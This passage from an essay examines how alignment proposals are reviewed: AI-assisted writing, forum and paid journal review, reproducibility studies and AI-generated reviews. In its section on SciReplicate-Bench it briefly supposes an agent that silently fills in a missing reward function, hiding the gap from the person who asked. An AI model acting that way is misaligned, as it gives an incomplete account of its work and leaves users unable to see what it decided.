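Mills's simpler advice is to write the idea without AI help, in a few sentences at first, and show it to other people. He warns that a paper written with an AI reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and that the AI's enthusiasm is no evidence of the idea's value. This was his judgement of 2025 models, not a measurement, and newer models may be better critics.

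### Does fluent text hide missing procedures?

An author who writes "the agent learns to care about people from their feedback" may get stuck on the next sentence and realise that they haven't decided who gives the feedback, or when. A model asked to expand the same sentence can produce three smooth paragraphs without settling either question. Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, summarises this worry as "A vague idea goes in; polished paragraphs come out." Stafiniak wrote the essay with Claude and accepts that this can happen, but still thinks one form of AI-assisted writing is worth defending.

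*Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (Mills, 2026) prompted that reply. Mills stops reading when he notices AI prose, much sooner than he would over typing errors. If many readers do the same, fluent AI text won't fool them into overlooking a missing reward function, but they will also miss a reward function that the text does specify. He still recommends using AI to check a draft. When he gave Claude the abstract of his essay, it raised two small points. He agreed with one and fixed it in his own words.

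All of this is opinion and personal experience. The closest measurements concern scientific papers. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports a study by de Vaan and colleagues, who found that papers written with AI help cited a wider range of work, including more books. Citing widely makes a paper look well researched, but the researchers couldn't evaluate whether the citations were appropriate and didn't know whether the research was any better.

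People also left out training procedures long before AI could write for them. Hibbard's 2001 column was clear and readable, but it had no equations or learning algorithm. So fluent AI text may have affected the number of such proposals more than how hard their gaps are to notice. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by collecting proposals that state a reward, deleting the reward from half of them, having a model polish half of each group, and asking readers what an engineer would still need to know.

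## Organised and paid review

A comment thread helps only if someone patient enough to ask questions happens to read the post. ARC's contest avoided this by judging every entry, but it covered a single problem and lasted about six weeks. Others have tried to organise criticism of alignment research more generally, first with volunteers and later with paid reviewers.

### Volunteers in 2021

In February 2021, Adam Shimi asked Alignment Forum readers which posts deserved a thorough review, and admitted to not knowing how to write one (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi 2021). Researchers there mostly commented on posts close to their own work. Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret planned to review a wider range in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, and turn the lessons into guidelines for an official process. Members of the LessWrong team supported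 the project, but it had no official standing.

Wentworth wanted authors to be able to request a review once they were confident in an idea, so that exploratory posts could stay rough. He offered five of his own posts, one of which claims that any plan is limited or unsafe if it relies on people using an AI safely or asking it the right questions. Another reader, Gordon Seidoh Worley, suggested a post about a "no free lunch" result that people's values can't be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. Worley kept seeing papers whose mechanisms were underspecified because they had a "free variable" that the authors hadn't noticed and that somebody would have to set.

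Worley also suggested reviewing a research agenda. Shimi wondered how useful that would be, since the part that could be reviewed seemed to be the underlying research. Collman saw no good reason to exclude agendas and thought early review could help when an agenda depends on specific assumptions. But he worried that reviewers might push researchers towards whatever is clear and easy to justify.

The resulting series, Shimi, Collman and Perret's *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, includes a review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". In that post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks what AI developers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times as much computing power. The reviewers wrote that the post's relevance depended mostly on whether so much computing power could arrive soon. An organiser of LessWrong's annual review later agreed with Kokotajlo that this misdescribed his argument.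 Three people reviewing a post in depth can evidently still misread it, just as Byrnes or an ARC judge could alone.

A reader also asked whether the reviewers had authors' permission, because academic review is usually private and public review might discourage people from writing. The answer was that anyone who publishes on an open research forum should value a careful review, but that reviewers should warn authors first. The series stayed small, and the Alignment Forum never adopted a formal review process.

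The website AI-Plans, which Kabir Kumar launched in 2023, lists proposals for aligning AI. Readers add criticisms to each proposal and vote on them, so the objections to a plan are in one place. This would have helped anyone trying to follow Hibbard and Yudkowsky across several mailing lists. The site has also run contests with prizes for the best critiques. But voters and judges reward criticisms that look convincing to them. If the plan's author never replies, nobody may notice that a winning critique attacked something the author didn't propose.

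### Would a reviewer notice?

Some of the people best placed to review alignment posts doubted that organised review would work. In the comments on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, Shah agreed that much alignment writing was confused or stated its points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. He wanted comments on the details, but expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing.

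Another commenter objected that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Suppose an author overlooks a fraction $a$ of the details that a proposal needs, and a reviewer would overlook a fraction $b$. If their oversights are independent, the fraction still missing after review is

$$a\,b$$

With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the reviewer is more careless than the author but still cuts the missing details from 30% to 15%. But if the reviewer overlooks every detail the author overlooked, the figure stays at 30%. Critics do sometimes share an author's blind spots, as when Hibbard accepted the tank story in 2006 despite disagreeing with Yudkowsky about almost everything else.

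Shah granted the point but kept his prediction. In his experience, forum commenters weren't good at engaging with details and typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. He reviewed other people's work mostly in private, and guessed that a public review would take about ten times the effort, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

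One commenter suggested splitting each review into two parts, the first on whether the research matters and the second on its details, because forum discussions were mostly about the first. Another said that alignment researchers avoid journals and conferences because a four-month wait is considered fast, few reviewers know the subject, many reviewers put in little effort, and many authors have never learned to write the kind of paper that gets accepted. This commenter had been considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks.

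### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, resembles that sketch. Its founders describe feedback on forums and preprints as "extremely uneven" and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They don't give figures, and they have an interest in finding a gap for their journal to fill. But Shimi's thread supports them. One respondent, Charlie Steiner, mentioned a post that had received no feedback, whereas Turner's diamond proposal attracted several leading researchers.

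Conferences assign reviewers to every paper, but this doesn't guarantee useful criticism. One conference rejected *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, as "too speculative", without identifying a claim to support or a detail to add. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2024. Reviewers may also lack expertise in the papers they are assigned. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) reported that when it reviewed all its papers in a single annual batch, papers went to reviewers who were available but not necessarily experts. In October 2026 it switched to accepting papers all year.

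The Alignment Journal also takes papers at any time and recruits reviewers for each one. Authors can suggest names, and researchers can nominate themselves after seeing a public list of papers under review. The founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Their example of a payment rule, in dollars, comes to

$$\text{pay}=m\,(100+20p)+100w+300b$$

where $p$ is the number of pages without appendices, $m$ is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and $w$ is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. The last term is a bonus for one extra task described below, with $b$ equal to 1 for the reviewer who does it and 0 for the others. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the bonus, would earn $1,500.

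Under this rule, an ordinary review of a two-page essay, delivered on time, would earn $140. The founders reason that long papers take more work to review, which is true if authors write everything down. But a two-page essay that omits its reward function could take longer to review than a long paper, because the reviewer would have to work out which rewards fit the text and whether the safety claim holds for each.

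The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with $50,000 to $200,000 for producing a typical research paper in the United States. They warn that payment could weaken the motivation of people who would have reviewed for free, tempt editors to favour their friends, or lead reviewers to argue about whether their work was excellent. Some reviewers can't accept money, including most government researchers and foreign students on education visas. The founders plan to let these reviewers send the fee to a charity, but consider this a much weaker incentive.

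### What readers see of a review

Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors, and the discussion is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, along with a reviewer abstract. The abstract covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, and who might want to read it. One of the reviewers writes the abstract and earns the bonus for this extra work. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract. They can ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they find the final wording unacceptable.

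The founders tried this out for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on the mathematics of alignment. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. With about 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, the cost was

$$2.5\times\$300+\$100=\$850$$

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference. This suggests paying them for the whole conversation, not just the first report, although the conference deadline may also explain the early speed. The founders had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the abstracts, but they found very little conflict. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet issued the payments or surveyed the participants. The trial also had no unpaid comparison group, so it shows that such a process can run smoothly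 but not that payment improved the reviews.

The published examples are better evidence that reviewer abstracts are useful. Aryeh Brill's paper for ODYSSEY offers a mathematical model of how AI abilities grow with model size. Brill writes in the abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a model is large enough. Rif A. Saurous adds in the reviewer abstract that nothing in this mathematical model is learned. The paper calculates the best way to divide a fixed capacity between specialised and general abilities, and leaves out the training process, the available data and the computing required. It also doesn't explain why so many general abilities appear at once. Someone who read only Brill's abstract could easily have taken the result as a prediction about trained systems.

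The instructions for reviewers probably helped. They asked for 150 to 500 words without an overall verdict. They also required reviewers to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak, which ruled out comments like "too speculative".

Readers will learn less about papers that fail, because the journal publishes reviewer abstracts only for accepted papers. After a rejection, the authors may publish the review discussion and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere, but neither has to. If a reviewer finds that a plan has no workable reward and the authors withdraw it without saying why, the next person with the same idea may never hear about the problem. ARC, by contrast, published the counterexamples it used.

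### Papers the journal will take

In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was considering papers by invitation only. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. After submissions opened, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One paper surveyed the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including debate and myopic training. Another examined when an agent trained to satisfy an imperfect stand-in for human values would cause a catastrophe.

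It is too early to tell whether the Alignment Journal finds gaps that forums miss. It also won't review most informal proposals, because it requires every submission to be on a preprint server such as arXiv, and its editors reject agenda and position essays without review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. joshc's post on handing safety research to AI would probably meet neither requirement. The journal accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong", so an author could submit a proposal that describes its training procedure in enough detail for someone to construct a counterexample.

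The journal also invites negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. Few venues reward researchers for reporting that they tried and failed to write down an idea's reward function.

Reviewers have to consider how easily others could reproduce a result. If the authors haven't shared the code, data or other materials needed to do so, the reviewer abstract should warn the reader. This is the closest the journal comes to checking for a missing training procedure. For a plan that nobody has run, the check would have to cover what an engineer needs to start.

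### Which written details help

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, working from the text without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), then tested which features of the papers were associated with success.

Papers were easier to reproduce if they stated their hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training, or were rated easy to read. Including pseudocode mattered less, since papers without any did about as well as those with detailed, code-like versions. A clear paragraph can apparently work as well, so critics may not need to ask for pseudocode in particular.

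When Raff emailed authors with questions, he reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of the others, one of the largest differences in the study. The replies probably supplied details missing from the text, but authors who reply may also have kept better records or done sounder work. Raff made all the attempts himself, so the results partly reflect what he already knew. Every paper in the study also described a method that its authors had presumably run. An informal proposal can lack details because nobody has chosen them, and then emailing the author won't recover them.

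AI agents now make such tests possible on a larger scale. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace and colleagues at OpenAI asked agents to repeat the experiments in 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference, writing their own code instead of using the authors'. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which contain 8,316 items in total. The best agent scored 21%, but the models tested date from early 2025, so the score is weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026.

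PaperBench's preparation reveals more about missing details than its scores do. PaperBench gave each agent a list of clarifications along with the paper, because the agent might otherwise have failed over something the paper left out. So even papers that reviewers had picked out as among the conference's best left questions that an implementer needed answered. Supplying the clarifications was sensible for a test of AI ability, but it filled the gaps that a study of written detail would measure.

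In *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), Xiang and colleagues left more of that difficulty in place by having models turn algorithm descriptions from 36 language-processing papers into working code. The best model's code ran correctly on 39% of the 100 tasks. They identified missing or inconsistent descriptions as a main obstacle. Stronger models may raise the score by guessing what the authors meant. A good guess is fine for reproducing a known result, because it can be checked against the published numbers. An untested safety plan has no such numbers, and an agent that fills in a missing reward without saying so will hide the problem from the person who asked.

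A critic can instead have several agents implement the same proposal independently and list every guess they had to make. If their reward functions differ, the critic has found a choice the proposal leaves open and can check whether the safety claim depends on it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the description is complete, because models trained on similar text may fill a gap in the same way.

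### What AI reviewers catch

AI review has become cheap enough to use on every submission. The Alignment Journal's survey of review tools describes a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). All 22,977 papers sent for full review got one AI-written review, clearly labelled and without a score or recommendation. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Refine, a specialist service, charges $30 to $50 for a report that takes about half an hour.

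The AAAI organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and committee members. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. They also complained of nitpicking, long-windedness and poor judgement of a paper's importance. The answers about usefulness were more mixed:

| Statement about the AI reviews | Share agreeing |
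|---|---|
| They caught problems that people would struggle to catch | 46.6% of reviewers |
| They missed problems that people would catch | 49.4% of reviewers |
| They changed my evaluation of the paper | 13.8% of reviewers |

The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than the people judging the papers. It also couldn't show how many real errors the reviews missed, because nobody has a full list of them. The researchers ran a separate test called SPECS, in which a language model planted errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. On average, the full review system found 21 percentage points more of the planted errors than a language model given a single instruction.

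SPECS used five kinds of error, in a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. None of the five is a missing training detail, and none of the studies in the journal's survey tests for one directly. A researcher could easily adapt the method by deleting the reward, the source of feedback or the stopping rule from a complete paper and counting how often the reviewer asks for it.

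Two other trials come closer. *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers on reports of clinical trials that its editors already expected to accept. The models noticed incomplete descriptions of how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, which some human reviewers had missed. A trial's conclusion can depend on this part of the procedure. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that compared papers with the conference's checklist, which asks whether a paper gives the necessary training details. More than 70% of the participating authors who answered a survey found the assistant useful, but some said it was inaccurate or too strict. The survey didn't measure how many missing details the assistant overlooked.

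Medicine and machine learning have standard lists of what a paper should report, so a model can check a paper against them. The journal's founders point out that alignment research has few settled conventions. They plan to use AI before human review to look for mistakes that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two. This works better for a false step in a proof than for a reward that the proposal never specifies. To confirm that the reward is missing, the editor would have to search the whole text, and then decide whether the argument needs one.

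AI can also improve human reviews. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested changes where a comment was vague, rude or already answered in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. For an alignment proposal, such a system might turn "this seems underspecified" into a question about who scores the agent's actions and when, which the author could answer in a sentence.

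The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely. It will probably show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that they don't all start from the same list of problems. This would preserve some of the independence that the $ab$ calculation relies on, but less if the reviewers have already consulted similar models. At the time of the journal's survey, its founders knew of no independent study systematically comparing the commercial review services with one another or with human reviewers.
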